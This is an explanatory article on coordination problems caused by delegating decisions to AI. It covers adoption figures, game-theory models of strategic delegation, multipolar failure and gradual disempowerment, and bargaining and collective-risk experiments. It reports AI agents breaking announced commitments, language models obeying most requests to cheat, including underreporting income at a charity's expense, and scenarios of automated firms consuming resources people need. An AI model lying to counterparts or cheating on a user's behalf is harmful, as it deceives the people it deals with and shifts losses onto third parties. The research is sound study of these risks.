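# Coordination problems created by widespread delegation to AI, between countries, levels of government and firms

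## Delegation to AI and the kinds of coordination problem

Delegation to AI means handing a task or decision to an artificial intelligence system that acts without a person approving each step. A bank delegates when it lets software decide loan applications, and so does a traveller who lets an AI assistant choose and book a flight. The principal is the person, firm or government the system acts for. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment account, or dealing with people and other agents.

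A coordination problem arises when parties' separate choices leave them, or others, worse off than a joint choice would. Overfishing, arms races and railways built to different gauges are old examples. Delegation to AI affects such problems because one principal's decision to delegate changes what others stand to gain or lose. A bank that uses AI to answer loan applicants in a minute takes customers from a bank that needs a week. The slower bank then has a reason to delegate too, even if both would have preferred to keep their loan officers.

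Both banks can end up poorer even when each bank's AI system does exactly what its owner wants, so a coordination problem can arise without any system failing its owner. Research on delegation often starts instead with the principal-agent problem, in which whoever does the work may have different aims from whoever assigned it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses this problem and treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with the task. An AI system can fail its principal in a related way, for instance by exploiting a loophole in the goal its designers set.

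### Advising, critiquing and acting

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a study of bargaining with AI help, distinguishes three degrees of reliance on AI. An advisor proposes a move and the person decides. A coach waits for the person's own proposal and comments on it before it is sent. A delegate decides and acts while the person watches. Ordinary chatbots mostly work as advisors, study modes that make the user reason first work as coaches, and products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent work as delegates. A single product can cover much of this range. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can draw up a plan, ask before each edit, or edit automatically, depending on the mode the user picks.

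In the strict sense, people delegate to an AI only when it acts for them, but the line between advising and acting isn't sharp. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use a wider definition that includes adopting an AI recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. For example, a loan officer who approves four hundred recommendations a day has in effect handed the decisions to the AI. The wider definition covers such cases, but delegation in this sense is much harder to measure. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that most existing studies record intentions or self-reported use, and few observe what people do with the advice.

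### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Many more firms use AI than let it act on their behalf. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in some business function around the turn of the year, and that 66% of users relied on it only to augment tasks. The Banque de France's *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) found that 67% of firms used generative AI, a quarter of them with coding tools, agents or similar tools. Differences in method probably explain much of the gap, since the French survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees and counts experimental use.

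Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), which reports McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The trade publisher PYMNTS found in November that 89% of large US companies used agentic AI, but only 20% would let agents complete tasks with approval or act independently. Because that 20% includes companies that would require approval, the share that would fully delegate decisions is presumably smaller.

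Organisations can also reduce what they permit AI agents to do. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let some software changes go live on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Some of this 19-point drop in a month may be due to differences in who responded.

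Governments, too, use AI more widely than they delegate to it. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), US agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the principal basis for an outcome. Of the uses whose status is known, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage or earlier. The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious target. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* sets out a plan to move half of government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years, with ministers judged partly on how fast they adopt it. Middle East AI News reported that 50 federal bodies began 90-day sprints in June to build their own agents. Whether the country meets its target will depend on what it counts. Mohamed Roushdy, a finance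 executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, thinks 50% is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas are still constrained.

Most individuals are still at the advice stage. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that US adults most commonly used chatbots to search for information, which 42% reported doing. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30*, only 28% of Americans were willing to let AI negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, and this was among the tasks they were most willing to hand over. Programmers delegate more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* cites Anthropic's own data showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions,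 while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experience may build trust, or people who trusted the tool from the start may have been more likely to keep using it.

Countries also start from very unequal levels of AI use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

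### Dilemmas, coordination games and externalities

Three structures account for most of the trouble that separate choices cause, and each needs a different remedy.

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. For example, two competing banks might each choose between restraint, where a loan officer reads every application, and delegation, where an AI system decides alone. In the table, the first number is what Bank A earns and the second is what Bank B earns.

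| | Bank B restrains | Bank B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Bank A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one of two banks delegates to AI, it wins customers because it is faster. If both delegate, neither gains an advantage and both bear the cost of the systems' mistakes. Bank A earns more by delegating whatever Bank B does: 4 instead of 3 if B does not delegate, and 2 instead of 1 if B does. The same is true for Bank B, so both delegate and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if neither had delegated.

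A promise of restraint is not enough by itself, because each bank still gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty above 1 makes restraint the better option if the regulator catches every breach. If it catches only half, the penalty must be above 2. Banks that face each other year after year may manage without a regulator if each threatens to delegate permanently once the other does. Breaking the deal then gains a bank 1 once but loses it 1 in every later year, so a bank does better by keeping the deal if it values a gain next year at more than half the same gain this year. The threat works only if each bank can see whether the other has delegated.

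Whether delegation creates a dilemma depends on the payoffs. Suppose the AI systems make fewer mistakes than tired loan officers, so that joint delegation earns each bank 3.5 instead of 2. Both banks still delegate, but both are now better off than if neither had. There is no longer a dilemma, and a rule that enforced restraint would do harm. Since the banks delegate in both cases, a race to adopt AI is not enough to show that a real case is a dilemma. That requires evidence about the payoffs.

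In a coordination game, each side wants to match the other's choice, and the difficulty is settling on one option. Suppose two countries must choose technical standard A or B for how AI agents prove whom they act for. If they match, agents can do business across the border and each country gains 3. If they differ, each gains nothing. Neither has a reason to cheat, since a country that drops the common standard falls from 3 to 0. They need a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out enough for each side to expect the other to pick it. This can be a draft from an international standards body or the standard the largest market already uses.

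Countries can still disagree bitterly in a coordination game. If one country's firms have already built for standard A, a match on A may be worth 4 to that country and 2 to its neighbour, with the gains reversed for B. The two will argue over which standard to adopt, but the country that loses the argument will keep to the result because 2 is better than the 0 it would get from a mismatch. Both countries can also get stuck on the worse standard. If B improves until a match on it would give each country 5, neither will switch from A on its own, so they have to switch together.

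An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who did not make the choice. Suppose a company saves 10 by letting an AI agent handle complaints. Customers whom the agent wrongly turns away go to a public ombudsman, and taxpayers pay 15 for the extra work. Society loses 5 overall, but the company has no reason to stop. Taxpayers could pay it 12 to go back to human staff, and both sides would be better off, but millions of people who each lose a little rarely organise. The usual remedy is a charge or a rule. A charge of 15 would stop this company but not one that saves 20. A ban is simpler to administer but would stop both.

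The banks' dilemma includes an externality, because each bank that delegates gains 1 and takes 2 from its rival. But since each bank can harm the other, each can offer restraint in exchange for the other's, and both would sign an enforceable agreement. The taxpayers have no comparable restraint to offer the company.

Mistaking one kind of coordination problem for another therefore leads to choosing the wrong institution. Inspectors add little to a standard that every country already wants to keep. A voluntary code on careful lending does little for the two banks, since each can endorse the code and go on delegating. A meeting between companies will not protect people who take no part in it, and may hurt them if the companies find it easier to agree at their expense.

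Real cases mix these structures, and three more terms describe the results. Race dynamics are the pressure to move faster or take more risk because a rival may get ahead. Regulatory arbitrage means locating an activity where the rules are laxer to avoid stricter ones, which weakens any price or rule that stops at a border. Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. It can close gaps between the provinces or states of one country, but it also removes stricter local rules that may have been doing some good.

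### What delegation adds to old problems

None of these structures needs AI. Delegation changes how fast they unfold, how often they arise and how well anyone can see them.

The need for human attention used to limit how many tasks people could take on. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) compared how people use its models to produce a blog post or article. The median conversation in the chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. Someone who no longer has to reply after every step can run ten tasks at once, and can start tasks that were never worth an hour of anybody's time. An externality too small to notice in one letter or query can matter when an agent sends a million. Agents spread quickly where they work well. By Anthropic's count, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent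 activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

Two AI systems that react to each other can go through many rounds before a person looks at the result, so a mistake or a spiral may go unchecked. Yet quick reactions also shorten the time during which one side can gain from breaking a deal, which makes restraint easier to sustain. That is good when the parties are rival armies, but bad when they are rival sellers whose restraint consists of not cutting prices. Delegation can also help groups because agents can search through more possible bargains than people have patience for. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, groups significantly raised their joint gains only when they could let the AI act.

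Many principals also rely on the same few models. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports the Pew survey's finding that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 44% use ChatGPT. People who consult the same system may make similar choices, and similar mistakes, without having agreed to. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno connect this to algorithmic monoculture, on which Kleinberg and Raghavan found in 2021 that an algorithm can improve each user's decisions and still lower overall welfare when everyone uses it. The effect is not certain, because different prompts, personalised systems and distrust of the advice all weaken it. Similarity can also be an advantage in a coordination game, where a shared model can supply the focal point.

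The last change is that outsiders find it hard to tell who or what made a decision. A user can change one setting so that an agent acts without asking for approval, and competitors and regulators may see no difference. A firm may truthfully report that a person approves every decision, even if that person has neither the time nor the information to refuse. Even governments struggle to describe their own systems. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses that US agencies had deployed lacked some of the risk information that the rules require. Decisions are harder to trace when agents pass work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that each agent in such a chain may forward a subtly wrong request without questioning it, so that no single agent looks responsible for the result.

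This weakens enforcement most. If a regulator can detect only one breach in ten, the penalty must exceed 10 to keep the two banks to their agreement, which is more than twice what either could earn in its best year.

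## Why each party delegates even when all would gain from restraint

The two banks in the lending example delegate because AI is faster. A principal can also gain from how rivals respond to its agent, even if the agent is no faster or cheaper than the principal. Economists call this strategic delegation. They developed the theory for human negotiators and managers, and it applies to AI agents only if rivals can see what an agent will do and its principal cannot easily change that.

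### Agents who cannot back down

A buyer who can always raise an offer will struggle to convince a seller that the current offer is final. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1980, first edition 1960) explained that the buyer can send an agent whose instructions are difficult or impossible to change, which helps if the seller knows this. The buyer can also appoint an agent whose interests differ from the buyer's own. In Schelling's example, a driver who threatens to sue over a car accident may well be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later cases.

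The tactic is risky when both sides use it. Suppose a seller would accept 90 and a buyer would pay 100, but the seller's agent has orders to take no less than 98 and the buyer's agent to pay no more than 92. No sale takes place, although any price between 90 and 100 would have left both better off. Schelling warned that such commitments can end in stalemate.

### Two firms that choose quantities

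John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed a market in which each owner cares only about profit but can reward a manager for sales as well as profit. The managers know each other's contracts when they decide how much to produce.

Suppose two firms sell the same product, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. An owner who simply maximises profit should produce half the difference between 90 and the rival's output. If both do so, each firm produces 30 units, the price is 40, and each firm earns a profit of 30 per unit, or 900 overall.

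Now the owner of Firm A appoints an agent and tells it to maximise profit plus 22.5 for every unit sold. The agent produces more than a profit-maximiser would, whatever Firm B does. Firm B's owner knows this and cuts output to 22.5, while Firm A's agent produces 45. The price falls to 32.5. Firm A earns 1,012.5 and Firm B earns 506.25.

Firm A's owner could not have achieved this by announcing an output of 45. If Firm B had cut its output to 22.5 in response, Firm A's best output would have been 33.75, so Firm B's owner would not have believed the announcement. Delegating to the agent makes an output of 45 believable because the agent prefers to produce that amount.

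Firm B's owner can appoint an agent too. When each owner picks the best bonus given the other's, both set it at 18. Each agent produces 36, the price falls to 28, and each firm earns 648. In the table, Firm A's profit comes first.

| | Firm B does not delegate | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A does not delegate** | 900, 900 | 506.25, 1,012.5 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 1,012.5, 506.25 | 648, 648 |

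This is a prisoner's dilemma that no owner can escape alone. An owner who went back to maximising profit while the rival's agent kept its bonus of 18 would earn only 576.

Buyers benefit from the firms' dilemma because the price drops from 40 to 28. They gain 792, more than the firms' combined loss of 504. A pact between the owners not to delegate would therefore harm customers more than it helped the firms. Fershtman and Judd also found that when one firm has lower costs, delegation shifts production towards it, which further improves efficiency.

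The effect depends on a firm having a few competitors. A monopolist has no rival to influence, and in a crowded market no single firm has much influence. With the same demand and costs, the best bonus is 18 for two firms, about 8 for ten and less than 1 for a hundred. Owners also need a reason to leave the decision to an agent instead of ordering a fixed output. In Fershtman and Judd's model, they delegate because the market is uncertain and only the manager sees its state before acting. An AI agent that reacts to orders and costs as they come in could play the same role.

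### Two firms that choose prices

The result reverses when firms with somewhat different products compete on price. Suppose each firm's unit sales equal 76 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, and each unit again costs 10. Without delegation, each firm charges 32 and earns 968.

An owner in this market wants the rival to charge more, and can bring this about by instructing an agent to act as if each unit cost 13. The agent sets a higher price, and the rival's best response is to raise its price as well. If only one owner does this, the firm that delegates earns about 972 and its rival about 1,004. If both do it, the price rises to 34 and each earns 1,008. Both owners again do best by delegating, but this time both gain and their customers pay more. A cartel would charge 43, so delegation moves the price a small part of the way to the cartel level without the owners having to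 talk to each other.

When firms compete on quantity, each owner wants an aggressive agent, because a rival does best to produce less if the owner's firm produces more. When they compete on price, a rival does best to raise its price if the other firm does, so each owner wants a mild agent. Banning delegation would hurt buyers in the quantity market and help them in the price market.

### Whether AI instructions are visible and binding

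Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers know each other's contracts and that owners seldom change them. Neither assumption fits most AI agents, because a company usually keeps its agent's instructions private and can rewrite them in seconds.

Secrecy removes most of the advantage of delegating. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) describes a 1991 result by the economist Michael Katz that a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without delegation if nobody outside can see the contracts. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the quantity example, if Firm A gives its agent the bonus of 22.5 in secret, Firm B has no reason to cut its output, so it keeps producing 30. Firm A's agent produces 41.25, the price drops to 28.75, and Firm A earns about 773 instead of 900, so an owner who foresees this will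 not offer the bonus.

Rivals may still notice that there is an agent, even if they cannot read its contract. Koçkesen and Ok use a bargaining example in which one person offers the other either $1 or $5 out of $6. Someone who bargains in person will accept $1, since the alternative is nothing. If that person pays for an agent instead, the proposer can reason that nobody would pay an agent just to accept $1, conclude that the agent must have orders to refuse it, and offer $5. The argument works only if the agent costs less than the $4 it gains and its orders cannot change once bargaining starts. It is weaker for AI agents because people also use them to save time, so a seller who meets a buyer's AI agent learns little about how tough its instructions are.

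Parties that deal with each other repeatedly can learn each other's incentives without seeing the contracts that set them. Fershtman and Judd expected managers to do this over time. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) found in *Unobserved Delegation* that hidden delegation can still be beneficial, depending partly on repetition and on the chance that others will observe it. Rivals can learn a lot from the behaviour of an AI agent that sets prices every hour. But its owner can let it build a reputation and then change its instructions.

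Visible and binding instructions can benefit all sides as well as give one side an edge. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the contracts, delegation can lead to any Pareto-optimal outcome, including mutual restraint in a prisoner's dilemma. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

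Software makes an especially strong version of this possible because one program can read another's code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both banks from the lending example used it, with cooperation meaning restraint, each would earn 3. If one bank switched to any other program, the other bank's program would defect, and the bank that switched would earn at most 2. More flexible programs search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, so they don't need an identical partner. In the paper's experiments with these flexible programs, cooperation increased as the programs received more information about each other. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* reports that language models playing games of this type adapt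 their programs to the opponent's code, and that a population of them settles close to an equilibrium.

<br>

Commercial agents are far from meeting these conditions. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that commitment through code is problematic when others cannot inspect all of the code or when its owner can change it after the inspection. An agent's announcement of what it will do is a poor substitute for code that others can verify. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had agents built on three leading models announce their moves in six games and then choose freely. The agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. The experiment did not test whether agents obey a principal's instructions, but it suggests that a rival should not rely on what an agent announces.

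Delegation can help even without mutual inspection if people cannot change their minds halfway through. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which a group had to reach a shared target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an agent in advance, probably because nobody could back out in response to what others did.

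### Many principals and no one in charge

Strategic delegation theory covers a few rivals with clear goals. Andrew Critch and David Krueger consider a broader range of cases in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), which classifies delegation by whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems. In their account, people who delegate need to understand, instruct and control a system. All three are harder when many people share a system, because they may disagree about who can inspect it, whose instructions take priority and who can switch it off. Methods for making one system serve one person well do not resolve these disagreements.

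Critch developed the competitive side of the argument in a 2021 essay, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In its main scenario, companies automate their management one after another because those that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they are using up resources that people need to survive and nobody can stop them. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because the outcome does not depend on which company takes each step. If one refuses, another takes its place. Persuading a single company to hold back would therefore achieve little, and only changing the conditions that all of them face would help.

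The essay describes a possible future and does not estimate how likely it is. Industries also differ in whether another company can always step in. Anyone can start an online shop, but a bank needs a licence, and a regulator that licenses every bank in a country can impose the same limit on all of them.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these systems serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and wages and other pay for labour about 60%, so businesses need people both as customers and as workers. If AI replaced most human work, that dependence would fade, and institutions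 would lose much of their reason to look after people.

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons to expect firms to make the switch:

- Firms that insist on close human oversight will make slower and worse decisions than competitors that do not.
- AI systems are easy to copy, whereas each new human expert needs years of training.
- Employers of people face wage rules, safety standards and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI.
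- Once firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they invest less in the human skills it requires, which makes automation more likely.

The changes could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to lobby against limits on doing so. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would depend less on its citizens' work and might pay less attention to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich through investments or public payments but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the worst outcome they describe, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

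The argument does not require any AI system to rebel or even malfunction, which makes it an important addition to theories of AI risk that start from a system with the wrong goals. But its conclusion depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything, owners and voters failing to redirect the gains, and failures in the economy, culture and government feeding each other. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect competitive pressure to delegate, but they do not measure how much market share a firm loses by keeping people in charge.

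Liability could considerably reduce the pressure to delegate. If loan applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects can sue, and the lawsuits cost a bank more than it gains by delegating, each bank does better to keep its loan officers, even without an agreement among banks. Liability works only if applicants can find out why the bank rejected them and can afford to sue, so it offers less protection against harm that is hard to trace or spread thinly across millions of people.

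### Delegating without checking

Competition can affect how carefully people use AI, as well as whether they use it. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, compares people who check AI output when the stakes call for it with people who accept whatever seems good enough. Checking takes time, and it is harder when wrong output is fluent. If most people check, everyone can rely on shared information, but each person can save time by leaving the checking to others. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which unchecked delegation prevails.

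Hila assumes the order of the payoffs and has no data on them. The assumption is plausible when other people suffer from an error. A programmer who publishes unchecked AI-written code passes its faults on to everyone who builds on it. The assumption is less plausible when the person who makes the error also suffers from it. A lawyer could lose a case, a client and a licence over one invented citation, so checking can be worth the effort.

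Hila also offers a formula for how people get locked in to delegation. The benefit of delegating is the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus a gain from doing what others do:

benefit = quality ÷ effort + *r* × number of people who delegate

Here *r* is the gain from each additional person who works the same way, for instance because colleagues share tools and expect the same pace. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them.

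As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 people, *r* is 0.01, and the same formula applies to checking. Delegated work takes an effort of 2, and its quality falls from 8 when few people delegate to 4 when everyone does. Checked work takes an effort of 3 and has a quality of 9. If everyone delegates, each person gets 4 ÷ 2 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 12, and a person who goes back to checking alone gets only about 3. If everyone checked, each would get 13, and nobody would want to switch back. This is a coordination game in which people are stuck on the worse option, so they would only need to switch together, and no policing would be needed.

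The lock-in disappears without the gain from matching others. Once everyone delegates, delegating earns 2 and checking earns 3, so people drift back to checking. A prisoner's dilemma appears only if unchecked errors also spoil the work of those who check, for example by contaminating the sources they consult. If that halved the quality of a lone checker's work to 4.5, checking would earn 1.5 against 2 for delegating. Someone who delegated while everyone else checked would earn 4, compared with 3 for the others, so a joint switch to checking would not last without some penalty for breaking it.

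Anyone choosing a remedy therefore needs to know whether errors reach careful users. Hila proposes disclosure rules, records of where information came from, audits and penalties. Disclosure and good records may be enough in a small team whose members want the same result and can discuss it, while audits and penalties matter more among strangers. Hila does not think full lock-in is inevitable, since a minority of users may keep checking because they value accuracy or understanding.

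### Evidence on why organisations delegate

Adoption surveys count the firms that use AI, but they rarely show whether those firms would prefer that no firm used it. A firm may delegate because it fears losing customers to a rival, because the system saves money whatever rivals do, or because a manager wants to look modern. Only the fear of rivals matches the pressure these theories describe, and even then the firms might be better off if they all delegated than if none did. In the public sector, the pressure to delegate can come from above, as in the United Arab Emirates.

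Adoption figures for 2026 show that most American firms that used AI did not let it act alone, which suggests that the pressure to give up control was still limited. Many customers were also wary, so a firm that keeps people in charge may win some business. This evidence counts against the idea that competition already forces firms to delegate fully, but it does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose prediction concerns more capable systems.

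Working hours offer a rough comparison. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that competition stops firms from turning higher productivity into shorter hours, because a firm that does so alone falls behind. Yet the historical research it cites shows that annual hours in industrial countries fell from more than 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, mostly before the 1970s, even though firms faced competitive pressure then too. The paper also cites research that attributes most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation, which unions had supported.

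A direct test would need firms whose rivals adopted AI for reasons unrelated to the firms' own prospects, for example because a supplier launched its agent in one region before another. If these firms then delegated more and earned less, and their customers gained nothing, that would be good evidence of a harmful dilemma. If profits rose along with prices, the market would look more like the price example, and customers, rather than firms, would need protection.

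## What AI delegates do to cooperation in experiments

Experiments can measure how delegation affects cooperation, which adoption surveys do not, because researchers set the payoffs, decide who may delegate and compare the results with groups that have no AI. Delegation has helped some groups and hurt others. In one experiment, people may have delegated too little.

### Bargaining with an advisor, a coach or a delegate

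In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently and did not know the others' values. Players took turns proposing swaps, and after nine turns they kept any gain over the value of their original chips. Everyone played three games in random order, with an AI advisor available in one, an AI coach in another and an AI delegate in the third. The same model powered all three, and players could choose not to use it on any turn.

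When asked which they would use if they played again, 44% of participants chose the advisor and 19% chose the delegate. But access to the delegate increased joint gains the most. Human-only groups in an earlier experiment had achieved about 54% of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points to this, compared with about 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor.

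Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". The AI proposed larger and more valuable trades than people did, but players with an advisor made 45% of their offers without it and changed some of the offers it suggested. Of the players who consulted the coach, only 30.5% then changed their offer. The filter cannot be the whole explanation, though, because accepted AI offers were about as common and as valuable in the advisor games as in the delegate games. The games differed mainly in the offers people made by hand, which created a joint gain of 3.1 per trade in delegate games and 2.7 in advisor games.

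One possible reason is that the delegates' bold offers improved the market for everybody. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6% more than players in the human-only groups. But skilled bargainers may have been more likely to play by hand. In the advisor games, non-users had no such advantage, although good AI offers were just as common. Zhu and colleagues therefore think self-selection explains at least part of the 21.6%.

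They call the result a social dilemma of adoption, because each person's reluctance to give up control makes the whole group worse off. Suppose that delegating earns a player 1 point and each of the other two players 1 point, but that losing control feels as bad as losing 1.5 points. Each player refuses to delegate, since 1 is less than 1.5. If all three delegated, each would gain 3 points and lose 1.5. This is the reverse of the two banks' problem, in which each bank delegates too much because it ignores the harm to its rival.

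The remedy depends on why people refused. If they disliked losing control, giving them a short time to veto the AI's offer might help. The instructions deliberately didn't tell them how good the AI was, so if that was why they refused, showing them its record might be enough.

The evidence for any group gain is fairly weak. If access to the delegate had no effect, chance would produce a gain this large about 3% of the time, or 10% after a correction for testing three kinds of help. Groups with the delegate also achieved an estimated 62% of the possible gain, more than the 59.5% that all-AI groups reached in simulation, even though players used the delegate for fewer than half of their offers. Some of the group gain may therefore come from differences between these players and the earlier human-only groups. The advisor and coach were also at a disadvantage, because waiting for the AI took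 about ten seconds of a 60-second turn.

### Committing to an agent in advance

A collective-risk game tests whether a group can avoid a shared loss. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), six players each started with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it all.

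In an equal split, each player pays 20 and keeps 20. If the other five contribute their share, a player who contributes nothing has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. So no player gains by abandoning an equal split that everyone else follows. Cooperation is still difficult because players don't know whether the others will pay, and each would like the others to pay more.

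Some participants played for themselves. Others chose one of five simple agents before the game, or programmed their own, and could not intervene once it started. The agents followed fixed rules, such as always contributing 2 or contributing only when others had contributed too little.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Agents that people chose | 13 of 15 |
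| Agents that people programmed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute part of the agents' success to commitment, since people who played for themselves often began by contributing 2 and later cut back, perhaps because they felt betrayed by others who gave less. Planning choices in advance may matter more than delegating them to a machine. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, people behaved more fairly when they acted through machines, and just as fairly when they only had to state their choices in advance.

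The samples were small. Agents succeeded in 20 of 23 groups and people in 8 of 12, and chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large for the agents about one time in six. Delegation also made payoffs more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, put 460 people in groups of four, with a contribution target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss if they missed it. People who programmed agents contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, but their groups reached the target less often. In the first game, 42 of 71 groups with agents reached it, compared with 37 of 44 groups without. The gap was widest when players could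 choose among five amounts per round instead of three, with about 91% of groups succeeding without agents and about half succeeding with them.

The agents' contributions were often close to the target on average, but individual groups landed well above or below it. People who played for themselves could top up the pool when they saw a shortfall coming, but people who had programmed an agent could not intervene. Near misses are especially costly in this game. If a group of four contributes 78, each member keeps 20.5 but has a 50% chance of losing it, which leaves 10.25 on average. Each would have kept 20 if the group had reached the target of 80, and would have averaged 20 if it had contributed nothing.

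Delegation seemed to help groups recover from failure. Terrucha and colleagues surprised participants with a second game and let them reprogram their agents. Participants whose groups had failed in the first game raised their contributions substantially. Among groups without agents, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, although only seven of these groups had failed.

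Whether commitment helps therefore depends on whether people do more harm by making mistakes or by being unable to adjust. *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma is better* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises a mathematical model in which people make mistakes during play but agents carry out their instructions perfectly. In the model, groups do better with agents over a wide range of error rates, even if people sometimes pick the wrong agent. In the 2025 experiment, the freedom to adjust helped people more than protection from their mistakes would have.

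### Vague instructions and dishonesty

People can also use an agent to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people one cent for each point they reported across ten die rolls. Participants either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them. In the first study, with 597 people, the researchers decided who would delegate. In the second, with 801 people, those assigned to a program could choose whether to use it. The two studies had almost the same results.

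| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the program and doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would when writing a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6". Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes people feel less guilty about cheating. The 15% figure deserves some caution, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who picked at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers directly.

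In further studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human or a language model. About a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and about 60% in a task where people could underreport their income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross.

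Cheating in the tax task creates an externality, since the charity loses what the cheat gains. Delegation could make such harms more common even if people's intentions stay the same, because a human assistant might refuse requests that an obedient model would carry out. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' cheating. The most effective one forbade the specific lie and came at the end of the user's instructions, but such prohibitions are hard to arrange for every task. The models tested are now old, so current models may comply at different rates.

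### Groups made only of AI agents

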